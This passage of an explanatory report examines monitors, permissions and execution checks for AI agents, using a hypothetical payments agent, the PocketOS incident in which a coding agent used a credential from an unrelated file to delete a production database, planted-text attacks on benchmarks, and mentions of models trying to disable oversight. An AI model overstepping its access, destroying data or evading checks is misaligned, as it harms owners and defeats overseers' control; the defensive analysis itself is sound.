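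Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a program enforces only safety properties. An example from *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows why. The rule is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Once the agent has paid, the run breaks the rule until the confirmation arrives. If the monitor allows the payment, the agent may crash and the confirmation may never come. If the monitor refuses, it blocks a run that might have ended well. Without information about the future, it has to refuse every payment, even though the rule permits them.

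*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) shows that nobody can screen all tools in advance for forbidden effects. Its argument uses a tool that runs an arbitrary program and makes a forbidden payment if that program ever finishes. Predicting whether the tool will make the payment means predicting whether the program will finish, which no general method can do. A monitor between the tool and the bank doesn't need to predict the payment, because it can wait until the tool tries to pay.

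Safety properties can also be combined. An agent watched by several halting monitors obeys all their rules, so a company can build a complicated policy from small checks and verify each separately. A stricter rule also enforces any looser rule it implies, as a £5,000 limit enforces a £10,000 limit. A monitor that refuses everything enforces every rule of this kind, but it is more or less the same as excluding the agent.

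### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Halting a program is a crude response. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, insert actions of their own, or do both. It requires a monitor to be sound, so that every action that takes effect obeys the rule, and transparent, so that runs that already obey the rule keep their meaning. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that blocks everything would count as a success.

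Ligatti and colleagues proved that even a monitor that can suppress and insert actions enforces only safety properties when the program may attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must let each good action through before it considers the next.

The monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a monitor that holds actions back while the program carries on as though they had happened. When the sequence so far is complete and legal, the monitor releases all of it, much as a database saves either all of a transaction or none of it. Such a monitor can enforce the confirmation rule by holding the payment until the agent confirms it. More generally, it can enforce what the paper calls renewal properties, where an endless run is legal exactly when it keeps returning to points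 at which everything so far is legal. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some other useful rules.

But some actions cannot wait. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor cannot let the program react to a reply and then undo the sending. Ray treats this as the normal situation for agents that send emails and move money. Ray proves that a check made before an irreversible action can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace one action with another. It therefore helps a company to delay actions where it can. If the bank holds the agent's payments until five o'clock, a check can examine the whole day's list before any money moves.

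### Four rules for the payments agent

| Rule | Can an outside check enforce it? | Information the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above £10,000 without a recorded approval | Yes | The amount, and an approval record that the agent cannot edit |
| No outside email after the agent has read a confidential file | Yes, with memory | What the agent has read so far |
| The agent eventually pays every valid invoice | No | No record of past steps is enough |
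| The company truly owes every payment | Only a stand-in for it | A matching order and delivery note |

The approval rule is easy to enforce, but it would still let through the £54,000 bill split into six payments. Ray analyses a rule that caps the total an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The check keeps a running total for each recipient and takes the date from a clock that the agent cannot influence. An agent could get around this by paying £9,000 a day for six days, so the company might total payments by purchase order instead. A check can enforce any of these rules, but someone has to anticipate split bills before writing a rule to stop them.

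To enforce the email rule, the monitor must remember whether the agent has read a file. Schneider's first example is almost the same rule, enforced by a monitor with two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor permanently to "file read", where it permits no messages. Ordinary permissions cannot enforce this rule, because they would let the agent read files and send email in any order.

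Schneider warns that whoever writes such a rule must find every way of sending a message, including the obscure ones. For the payments agent these include calendar invitations, web searches and the reference line on a bank transfer, which the supplier can read. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* proves that a monitor cannot enforce limits on behaviour it does not observe. How precisely a check can apply a policy also depends on the agent's tools. In an example from *Tether* (2026), a policy against uploading copies of one confidential file is precise when the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but only approximate when it has a general command line, because each action then reaches the check as a string of text. And if the agent can note a confidential price in its long-term memory on Monday and read it back on Tuesday, the check has to treat the memory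 as confidential as well.

The company presumably wants only to stop emails from revealing anything confidential, but Schneider shows that a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce exactly that. An email reveals the price list if the agent would have written something different had the prices been different, so the monitor would have to compare this run with runs that never happened. The enforceable rule prevents such leaks, at least by email, but it also bans harmless messages. If the company counts bank details as confidential, for example, the agent reads a confidential record for every invoice and afterwards cannot write to the printing firm to ask about the new account number.

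The rule that the agent eventually pays every valid invoice has no definite point of failure, because an invoice that is still open today could be paid tomorrow. Requiring payment within 30 days is a safety property, since an unpaid invoice clearly violates the rule on day 31. But Schneider shows that a halting monitor cannot enforce this deadline either, because time keeps passing after the agent is stopped. A deadline counted in the agent's steps is enforceable. If the limit is 50 steps, the monitor can halt the agent at step 50 so that it never breaks the rule, but the supplier is still unpaid.

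Suppressing and inserting actions does not help when invoices overlap. Ligatti and colleagues consider a program that keeps opening resources and must eventually close each one. If it always opens another before closing the last, it may obey the rule without ever having everything closed at once, so the monitor never finds a safe point to release the actions it has held back. With 400 invoices arriving every working day, the company always has some open too. The company could instead schedule an ordinary program to pay any matched invoice still open on day 25. This would work as long as the company had the money, but the program would be doing the agent's job, and a supporter of exclusion could fairly ask why the program should not pay all the matched invoices.

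Whether the company owes a payment depends on facts that are not in the tool call, such as whether the right paper arrived. Ligatti and colleagues list rules that depend on hidden facts among those a monitor may be unable to enforce. A check can instead require a purchase order for the same amount and a delivery note. Unlike the email ban, which is stricter than its aim, this rule can be too lenient or too strict. It lets through a bill for a delivery that a warehouse worker signed for without opening the boxes, and it blocks payment to a plumber who came out on a Sunday without an order. Even if the check enforces the rule perfectly, it can't guarantee that the company owes the money.

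A company could also ask a second model to judge whether each bill is genuine. The guarantee would then be statistical. Suppose the judge catches 90% of bad invoices and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. Each day it would stop an average of 3.6 of the four bad invoices, along with about 20 good ones. A stricter judge would catch more bad invoices but also block more good ones. Ray proves that for any fixed information there is a best possible trade-off between these two errors, and that no combination of judges working from the same information can beat it. A method for setting the threshold from past examples can guarantee a chosen miss rate on average, though sometimes only by blocking everything. That guarantee assumes that future violations resemble past ones, and thieves have a strong incentive to make them different.

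### Rules about whole sequences

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, put rules like these into one general form. All three are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that builds software of this kind, and their paper reports no experiments, so its value lies in the definitions. They call an agent's run a path, P = (s₁, …, sₙ). Each step has a type, an input and an output, and it may be a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a task handed to another agent. A rule is a function

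π(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's registered identity, Pᵢ is its path up to step i, s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a record that all the company's agents share. The function returns the probability that taking s* would break the rule, which is 0 or 1 for most practical rules. It has to be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision.

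The function takes the agent's path as an input because many violations arise only from a combination of steps. An agent may be allowed to read a database and to send an email, but doing both in that order may leak data. Ordinary permissions are a special case in which the function uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The shared record covers violations that no single agent's path contains. In the paper's example, a bank's advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to an agent on the trading side. The exchange breaches the barrier between them, although each agent stays within its own permissions.

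The check can keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading all of it each time. The summary might record the most confidential data so far, whether an approval has occurred and how many steps the agent has taken. This is Schneider's two-state monitor with a few more states. *VIGIL* (2026) extends the reference monitor in the same way, with rules that allow an action only after a particular safeguard has run.

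Kaptein and colleagues explain that instructions in a prompt change how likely each path is without evaluating any path or blocking any action, so they are not rules in this sense. Suppose the payments agent meets an unfamiliar account number on 1% of its 100,000 invoices a year, or 1,000 times, and pays without asking 3% of the time. It would then make 30 payments a year to accounts that nobody has verified. If a firm instruction cuts the 3% to 0.1%, the expected number falls to one. But the chance of at least one such payment in a year is still 63%, and a thief who finds the right wording can make such a payment more likely on any particular invoice. A check that compares account numbers with the company's records stops every such payment that passes through it, provided the records are right.

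The framework is weaker where its rules return something between 0 and 1. To combine them, Kaptein and colleagues compute the chance that an action breaks at least one rule as

v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

With ten rules that each return 5%, the combined score v is about 40%, so the system might block an action that no single rule would have stopped, a problem the paper acknowledges. The formula also gives the true probability only if the rules fail independently, and violations of related rules probably occur together. Kyvvu's software currently treats the scores as measures of severity, because the data needed to turn them into probabilities does not yet exist.

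The company is then supposed to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a budget, B. This is a sensible way to manage risk, but it limits the average number of violations and doesn't rule any out. The budget, as defined, also counts only the score at the last step of each task. An agent that paid a thief at step six and wrote a polite closing message at step nine could end with a low score, unless the rules carried the earlier violation forward.

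The scheme depends on two assumptions. The first is that no action can avoid the check. An agent that writes and runs its own code may find a way around it, so Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting or isolating code execution in high-risk work. The second is that agents do not plan their way around the rules. Kaptein and colleagues consider this reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but call it fragile. It looks even more fragile given the tests Adewumi and colleagues cite, in which strongly nudged models tried to disable oversight. A rule that returns only 0 or 1 depends less on this second assumption, because an agent that understands a payment limit perfectly still cannot exceed it, though it can look for something harmful that the limit allows.

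### The rule as written and the aim behind it

Suppose the payments agent starts paying every bill on the day it arrives instead of the day it is due. Each payment has an order and a delivery note, goes to the right account and is below the limit. The company could still run out of cash just before payday. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), which proposes passing every action through a check, also acknowledges that a program under such control can carry out a harmful plan if each action in it is authorised, and that whether the policy is right is a separate question.

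The company could add a rule that keeps enough cash for wages, but only once somebody has thought of it. A general rule against causing harm wouldn't require anyone to foresee each case, but no monitor could apply it reliably. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that no program watching a sufficiently complex system can judge correctly, in every case, whether the system's next action will do harm. The same paper accepts that people can specify narrow targets, such as a list of approved actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking agents, finds that monitoring at runtime offers the best mix of practicality and demonstrated improvement, but that its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. It concludes that no current system can reliably ensure, at scale, that a task made up of safe actions is itself safe.

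With a check outside the model, supporters of bounded use can guarantee that certain named events will not happen, including some that averages handle badly. If the agent's total payments are capped at £1.5 million per day, it has room above the usual £1 million, but emptying a £20 million account would take at least 14 working days. Nobody needs to estimate a one-in-100-million chance of losing it all in an afternoon. Supporters of exclusion are right that ruling out a list of events does not rule out all harm. Their case is strongest where nobody can define the worst outcome in terms a program can test. A program can easily test whether a payment is above £10,000, but not whether a treatment is medically necessary, and there is no equivalent of a delivery note to check that against.

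The usual reply is that human institutions also enforce rules that only approximate their aims. Clerks match orders to delivery notes because they cannot open every box, and police enforce speed limits because they cannot measure careful driving. Schneider notes that software engineers have long had to turn loose requirements into exact rules. They test those rules by working out the consequences and trying them on particular cases. A standard that required agents to obey the aim itself would also disqualify the clerks.

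The reply is sound in principle, but it does not show that the same stand-in works equally well for an agent. A clerk who matches the documents may also notice that the delivery note is dated on a Sunday and phone the warehouse, and a clerk who keeps running into a limit will usually ask why it is there. An agent that is refused may instead try another route. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can lead agents to act in ways nobody anticipated, and Ray shows that trials without the check may not predict how an agent behaves with it when blocking changes what the agent proposes next. The company therefore has to test the agent and the check together.

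Such a test could favour either the agent or the clerks. On the figures used earlier, with controls at 50p an invoice and a £2,500 loss per error, the agent costs £5.25 less per invoice than the clerks if the matching rule stops three of its four daily errors. If the rule stops only two, the clerks remain cheaper. The company cannot learn from a proof about the check how many errors the rule will stop.

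## Permissions and checks on each action

Permissions determine in advance which systems an agent can reach and what it can do there. An execution check outside the model then reviews each call that the permissions allow. If the payments agent's bank login can prepare payments but not release them, text on an invoice can't make the agent release money, and the company needs no rule about releasing payments.

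### Permissions for an agent

Giving the payments agent a clerk's login is the easiest way to connect it to the bank. But then the bank can't set a lower limit for the agent than for the clerk, the records show the clerk making every payment, and the company can't shut out the agent without shutting out the clerk. A separate identity for each agent solves these problems but doesn't make the agent trustworthy. In the Five Eyes agencies' procurement example, the attacker did the damage under the agent's own identity.

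The principle of least privilege is to give each identity only the permissions its work requires. The payments agent needs to read purchase orders and supplier records and to make payments up to £10,000. It does not need to edit the supplier records, and letting it do so would defeat a check that compares account numbers with those records, because the agent could change the record before paying.

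Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps the agent will take. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that different routes to the same goal can require different permissions. The payments agent might read a scanned invoice with software on the company's own machines or send it to an outside service, which would disclose the supplier's bank details to another firm. Permission to read a document does not include permission to pass it on, so the company has to decide which routes to allow before the agent picks one.

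A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity to another system. A stolen credential is less useful if it expires soon. In October 2026 the cloud company Railway disclosed that an intruder might have obtained secrets that customers had stored there, including passwords and keys. Datta (2026) reports in *Railway's security incident* that Railway responded by invalidating the access tokens that customers had created before the break-in. If those tokens had expired within an hour, most would already have been useless to the intruder. Datta also describes a database product whose password always allows reading and writing the whole database, so customers could not get a narrower credential.

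Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach is safer still. In some designs in Zhou and Zhang's survey, an intermediary holds them. The agent submits a request, and the intermediary checks it against what the user approved before carrying it out. Someone who gains control of the agent can still request bad payments but can't copy the bank password and use it elsewhere.

Companies have long applied separation of duties to payments, so that the person who prepares a payment cannot also approve it. *Toward a Science of Intent* uses this as an example of steps that are each authorised but prohibited together, since a user may have permission to draft and approve payments but not to do both for the same one. The rule also applies to agents, but an approving agent that runs on the same model and reads the same text as the preparing agent is a weaker check than a second person. The two agents may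 well make the same mistake about an invoice, which two clerks seldom do.

These measures all help with what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program to use its greater rights on their behalf. For example, a thief with no access to a company's bank account could send a doctored invoice to the payments agent, which does have access. If the agent then pays the wrong account, the bank receives a valid request from an identity with permission to pay. Permissions attached to identities cannot catch this and can only limit what the thief can do through the agent.

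### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its coding agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live PocketOS database with no attacker involved.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. A credential did not match, and the agent set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's software. It needed a token to do so, searched for one, and found it in a file unrelated to the job. One request to Railway's programming interface then deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the production database, with the customers' live data, and Railway kept the volume's backups inside the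 same volume.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It also quoted two instructions: not to guess, and not to run destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The deletion went through a different system, so the second rule as quoted did not strictly cover it. The reply is good evidence of the rules' wording but weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an angry question. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and the model could have failed to follow even a better-worded rule.

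The permissions were a separate and more important failure. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave full control of the company's Railway account. Crane complains that Railway offered nothing narrower. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, and that apps from other companies could obtain specific permissions from the user, but that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

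Both accounts may be right, because limits by workspace or project restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. If the web domains belonged to the live service, as seems likely, a token limited to that project could presumably still have deleted its database. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Railway would then have refused the deletion even if the agent had made the same wrong guess.

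Other limits were missing too. Deletions in Railway's web dashboard took effect after 48 hours, and customers could undo them until then, but deletions through the older interface that the agent used were immediate. Railway has since added the delay to that interface. Nothing kept the agent from reading a file unrelated to its job, in which Crane's company had left a powerful credential. Crane told a critic that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026).

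PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and its staff rebuilt recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while rental customers stood at the counters. Railway eventually recovered the data from separate off-site backups that it kept for disasters. Its chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's message of 27 April that the data was back. The recovery depended on copies that the deletion had not destroyed, so keeping such copies is itself a control.

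The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Crane's post describes a Friday afternoon and places the deletion one day after an announcement that Railway made on 23 April. Leib's article implies Saturday 25 April.

Using a stronger model does not reliably prevent destructive mistakes. In July 2026 a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data. Antipov (2026) describes the case on a Russian security news site, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, as a lesson in the danger of unlimited permissions.

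### One payment through an execution check

Permissions alone are not enough, because the payments agent must be able to make payments. An execution check examines each payment as the agent proposes it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes one such check in detail; the paper comes from the company that develops it.

If the agent proposes to pay the printing firm £2,480, the check first rewrites the proposal in a standard form. Agents can express the same action in many ways, with the fields in a different order or a stray space at the end, and a rule that matches one version might miss another. In Fatmi's example, three differently written requests to send the same email reduce to one standard text. The software then computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the standard text changes.

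Next the check applies the company's current rules to the standard form and to relevant facts about the company's systems, such as how much the agent has already paid out that day. It then allows the payment, refuses it, or refers it to a person. This stage uses no language model, and the same inputs always give the same result. If the check crashes or runs out of time, the payment doesn't go ahead. Fatmi forced such failures 200 times, and every one ended in a refusal or a referral.

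When the check allows a payment, it issues a signed permit containing the fingerprint. The program that holds the bank connection pays only if the fingerprint on the permit matches the requested payment, so the agent cannot get approval for £2,480 and then send £24,800. The check also records the decision and the inputs that led to it.

The fingerprint also helps prevent double payments. Fatmi sent a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, and the system never carried it out twice. For payments, though, the standard form would need enough detail to tell similar requests apart. If it contained only an amount and an account number, the system would treat March's rent as a repeat of February's and refuse to pay it. Including the invoice number would fix that, as long as the agent read the number correctly.

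### Why an approval can go stale

An approval may be out of date by the time the payment happens. If the bank holds the agent's payments until five o'clock, a payment approved at nine in the morning goes out eight hours later. In the meantime the printing firm may have reported that someone hacked its email, the warehouse may have withdrawn the delivery note, or the agent may have changed the payment. Zhou and Zhang also discuss retries. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the agent doesn't know whether the first payment went through, and trying again may pay the firm twice.

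*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about this gap. In its scheme, a positive decision produces a document that fixes the exact action, the versions of the rules, the supporting evidence and the conditions under which the decision holds. The action still cannot go ahead until the system issues a separate execution grant, which works once, for that action only, and can expire or be revoked. When someone tries to use the grant, the system checks that it is still valid. If any fact that mattered to the decision has changed, the system must refuse the action or make a fresh decision.

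The scheme also classes each required piece of evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with something else, and accepts only valid items. It has two layers of rules, and the lower layer can add requirements but cannot remove any set by the upper one. A department at the hypothetical company could therefore require a second signature on certain invoices but could not waive the delivery note.

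Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested a small version that handles one kind of financial transfer. All 49 of their prepared cases gave the specified result. In 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded each time. In another 100, one process tried to revoke a grant while another tried to use it, and every trial ended in a permitted state. These tests show that the design can run as specified. Wu and colleagues state that this does not establish whether the evidence is true, whether the instructions captured what the person wanted, or whether every payment actually goes through the gate.

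Faramesh handles staleness similarly, by putting the rule version and a fingerprint of the relevant facts into each permit. Fatmi tried 50,000 times to act on a permit from an outdated rule version, and the system blocked every attempt. But someone has to choose which facts are relevant. If they include the day's running total, each payment changes the total and invalidates every permit still waiting. If they leave it out, two permits each within the £1.5 million cap could together exceed it.

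### What different systems check

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, try to keep an agent to the tools and details that its current task requires. A rule might allow payments only to one account and only up to one amount, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. Writing such rules for every task by hand would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. This would be dangerous if the model could loosen the rules after reading a doctored invoice. To prevent that, a solver (a program that settles questions of logic) compares the old rules P with the new rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, an update takes effect automatically only when

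A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update to the agent's rules can skip approval only if the solver finds that the new rules allow nothing the old rules did not. After the payments agent looks up the printing firm's order, for example, an update might narrow its rules from paying any known supplier to paying this firm £2,480, and the solver would allow it. If the text of the invoice led the model to propose a new account number, the solver would find that the new rules allowed more than the old ones and hold the update for approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

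Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which text planted in an agent's data directs it to do something harmful. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, messaging, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which covers ten other kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent. The tests automatically approved every expansion of the agents' permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the AgentDojo rules and expansions, no attack succeeded. The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that planted text steers easily. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, a similar proportional reduction from a much lower starting rate.

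Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within what the task needs. If the agent's job is to choose a supplier, a misleading advertisement can still sway the choice. The attacks that succeeded on ASB mostly used harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that people could have distinguished them without being told which tools to trust.

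*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets people write rules for many kinds of agent, from coding assistants to self-driving cars. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. In the paper's introductory example, a rule stops any bank transfer to someone outside the user's family until the user confirms it. For the payments agent, a payment could trigger a rule that checks whether the account number is in the company's records and refers the payment to a clerk if it isn't.

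The team, from Singapore Management University, reports that its rules stopped over 90% of unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests, but the 58 programs in two of the categories turned out not to contain the flaw in question. The rules flagged 333 of the remaining 364, or 91%. A person reviewing the flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. In tests with a simulated robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that they tested, so the rules would probably miss unfamiliar risks more often.

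Such rules probably would not have saved the PocketOS database. AgentSpec's example condition for destructive commands looks for the standard deletion command, but the PocketOS agent sent a web request with the instruction to delete in its text. Someone could have written a condition for that request too, but only by anticipating it. Railway was much better placed to check, because its own software received the request as a named operation on a named volume. Checks generally work best in the system that carries out the action.

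*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), from the University of Klagenfurt, sets out the most elaborate rules. Its system checks each action against a set of rules and checks that the required documents are of the right type, current and from a suitable source. No number of weak documents can replace a missing approval. If any rule forbids the action, the system refuses it, even if other rules allow it. If a rule calls for review, a required document is missing or no rule applies, the system sends the action to a person. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

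The team generated 60,000 artificial cases, including forged signatures, outdated evidence and unfamiliar actions. The system made no wrong approvals and agreed with the correct answer 98.9% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the correct answers followed the same principles as the system, which makes these results less impressive. Removing one control at a time was more informative. The system wrongly approved 29% of all cases without the document requirement, 21% without the priority for refusals, and 13% without the referral of unknown actions.

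A second test used 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled the cases independently, agreed on all of them, and would have allowed 80. VeriWeave again made no wrong approvals, but it sent 30 of those 80 to review. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, did better, with no wrong approvals and only one needless review. Because the people would have refused or referred only 70 cases, either system could still have a true wrong-approval rate of about 4%. The test also did not include any attempts to persuade the model into a wrong approval.

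If the same proportion held for the payments agent, about 150 of its 396 correct invoices would go to a clerk each day. At six minutes each, that is 15 hours of work, which would cost £300 of the £800 a day that the agent saves before the cost of controls. The proportion for invoices could be very different, since the test cases came from public administration, IT and data governance. The company should be able to measure it easily by trying the rules on past invoices.

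In every case the people who built the system also ran the tests.

| System | What it checks | Harm stopped in tests | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tool and details, against rules for the current task | Successful attacks down from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Little or none |
| AgentSpec | Conditions set by people, whenever a chosen event occurs | 91% of risky programs flagged; all hazardous robot tasks prevented | Safe robot tasks completed down from 58.6% to 54.3% |
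| Faramesh | Action in standard form, against rules and current facts; permit at execution | All listed attempts at bypassing the check failed | Not part of the tests |
| VeriWeave | Rules and required documents | No wrong approvals in 60,000 artificial and 150 labelled cases | 30 of 80 acceptable cases sent to review |
| Execution grants | Whether a decision still covers exactly this action | One use per grant in 100 trials of 32 simultaneous attempts | Not part of the tests |

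Fatmi reports 99.87% coverage for Faramesh with deliberate bypass attempts included, defining coverage as the share of attempts that either had a valid permit or did not run. Read literally, this means that 13 attempts in 10,000 ran without a permit, yet the paper also reports that none of the listed bypasses succeeded. Fatmi attributes the gap to test requests that the harness injected. That may well be right, but a company considering the product should ask to see those cases.

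These checks add little delay. Evaluating AgentSpec's conditions took one to three milliseconds, while the coding agent's whole task took an average of 25 seconds. Faramesh took a median of 2.2 milliseconds on one desktop computer. VeriWeave averaged about 10 milliseconds with four simultaneous requests, and with 32 it made 95% of its decisions within 109 milliseconds. At 109 milliseconds each, checking 400 payments would add less than a minute to the day, though any payment referred to a clerk would also have to wait for the clerk's decision.

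### Delegation envelopes

All these systems draw a line around what an agent may do by itself. *Toward a Science of Intent* gives a formal definition of the region inside the line, the delegation envelope. If A is the set of actions available to the agent, the fixed version of the envelope is

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

An action is inside the envelope if it fits the task (σ), rests on acceptable evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and falls within the authority the institution has delegated (ι). The paper's example is an agent that rebooks business travel. It must use airline data less than 15 minutes old, and it may act alone only on domestic trips in the same cabin class when the fare rises by no more than 200. For the payments agent, these four tests might require a bill that matches an order, a current delivery note, payment through the bank's approved channel,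 and an amount of at most £10,000.

Checking each action separately is not enough, as the £54,000 bill split into six parts shows. The paper also defines an envelope for whole sequences of actions. Every step must be inside its own envelope, and the sequence must pass a further test, G, which covers matters such as the order of steps, separation of duties and cumulative risk. A limit on the total paid per bill would belong in G.

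In practice, software often cannot say for certain whether an action passes the tests. Whether an email from a supplier counts as confirming a new account number is a matter of interpretation. The paper's second definition allows for this:

D_α = {a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K] ≥ α(R(a))}

The left side of the inequality is the probability that the action passes all four tests, given the history so far, h, and the written task specification, K. R(a) is the action's severity, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The company might require 95% for a £200 payment and 99.9% for one of £9,000. *Toward a Science of Intent* is a conceptual paper without experiments, and both its authors are executives of a company that develops related systems.

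The probabilistic version could give agents more room, but it is a different kind of limit. An ordinary program can enforce a probability threshold whatever the model outputs, but the probability itself usually comes from a model that has read the invoice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that language models often misstate their confidence. Suppose that all 400 daily payments just clear a threshold of 99.9%. If the estimates are accurate, an average of 0.4 payments a day fail one of the four tests. If the true probability is 99%, an average of four a day fail, as many errors as the payments agent makes without any controls.

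The company could detect this kind of overconfidence by testing the model's estimates against past invoices, and could raise the threshold to compensate. A thief is harder to guard against, because they can keep rewriting an invoice until the model is confident about it. The invoice then meets the threshold without meeting the condition that the threshold stands in for, so a limit that rests on a model's confidence is not enforceable in the sense that matters here.

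The paper also proposes a measure of an envelope's stability. Someone rewords the specification without changing its meaning and compares the actions that the two versions allow. If 100 actions are allowed by at least one version and ten of those are allowed by only one, stability for that rewording is 0.9. A low score is a good reason not to rely on the envelope, but a high score is weaker evidence that the envelope is right, since a model can be consistently wrong.

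A model's confidence is still useful if it can only restrict what the model may do. The company could set fixed limits, such as known accounts, matching orders and the £10,000 cap, and send a payment within them to a clerk when the model's confidence is low. An overconfident model would then leave the company no worse off than the fixed limits alone. VeriWeave uses a learned score for document quality in roughly this way. The score can keep a document from counting, but it cannot override a refusal or supply a missing rule. When the researchers tested the score as a probability, it was off by about 23 percentage points on average, and they chose not to treat it as one.

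### What the rules cost

An execution check applies a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. It also warns that Progent's automatic updates might loosen the rules after the agent reads hostile text. The solver largely addresses this second problem, but only if whoever approves expansions reads them.

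Models can write rules too, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write AgentSpec rules from descriptions and a few examples. The rules caught 87% of risky programs that o1 had not encountered. Some rules were too narrow, protecting the particular system files mentioned in the examples but missing similar ones. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent dangerous pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Newer models presumably write better rules, but a person still has to notice when a rule blocks too much or too little.

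People can sensibly write a short list of outer limits and let a model write narrower rules for each task within them. Progent supports this by preventing task rules from overriding the prohibitions in a company's fixed rules. A faulty task rule can then block legitimate work or allow an action it should have blocked, but it can't allow anything the outer limits forbid. The payments agent's outer limits might fit in ten lines, which the finance director could read and sign.

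Rules also need upkeep. The earlier figure of 1,000 unfamiliar account numbers a year comes to about four each working day. For each one, someone has to phone the supplier and update the records. If staff fall behind, the check will block genuine payments and people will press for exceptions. Changing the rules can also have unexpected effects. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend running every proposed version on a saved set of cases and listing which decisions change, so that a reviewer sees the newly allowed payments as well as the edited text. *Toward a Science of Intent* proves that making every test stricter can only shrink the envelope, but this no longer holds if the agent also gets a new tool. A company that tightens its payment rules and connects the agent to a card account in the same week may end up with a looser system.

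Zhou and Zhang recommend evaluating agents by the unauthorised effects they could still cause, as well as by what they have done. The PocketOS deletion supports this. That morning, a review of the agent's past behaviour might have found nothing wrong, but a review of the credentials it could reach would have found one that could delete everything. Credential reviews have to be repeated because staff keep creating new tokens and leaving them in files.

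The last drawback of a narrow scope is that it rules out many of the unplanned situations that companies want agents to handle. If a payments agent can pay only known accounts, for matched orders, below a limit, an ordinary matching program could do the same work. The agent's distinct contribution is in other tasks, such as reading untidy invoices, working out which order a bill belongs to and drafting questions to suppliers. The company could leave those tasks to the agent and have the matching program make the payments. Supporters of bounded use would call this least privilege, and supporters of exclusion could fairly say that it keeps the agent out of the consequential step.

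## Human approval

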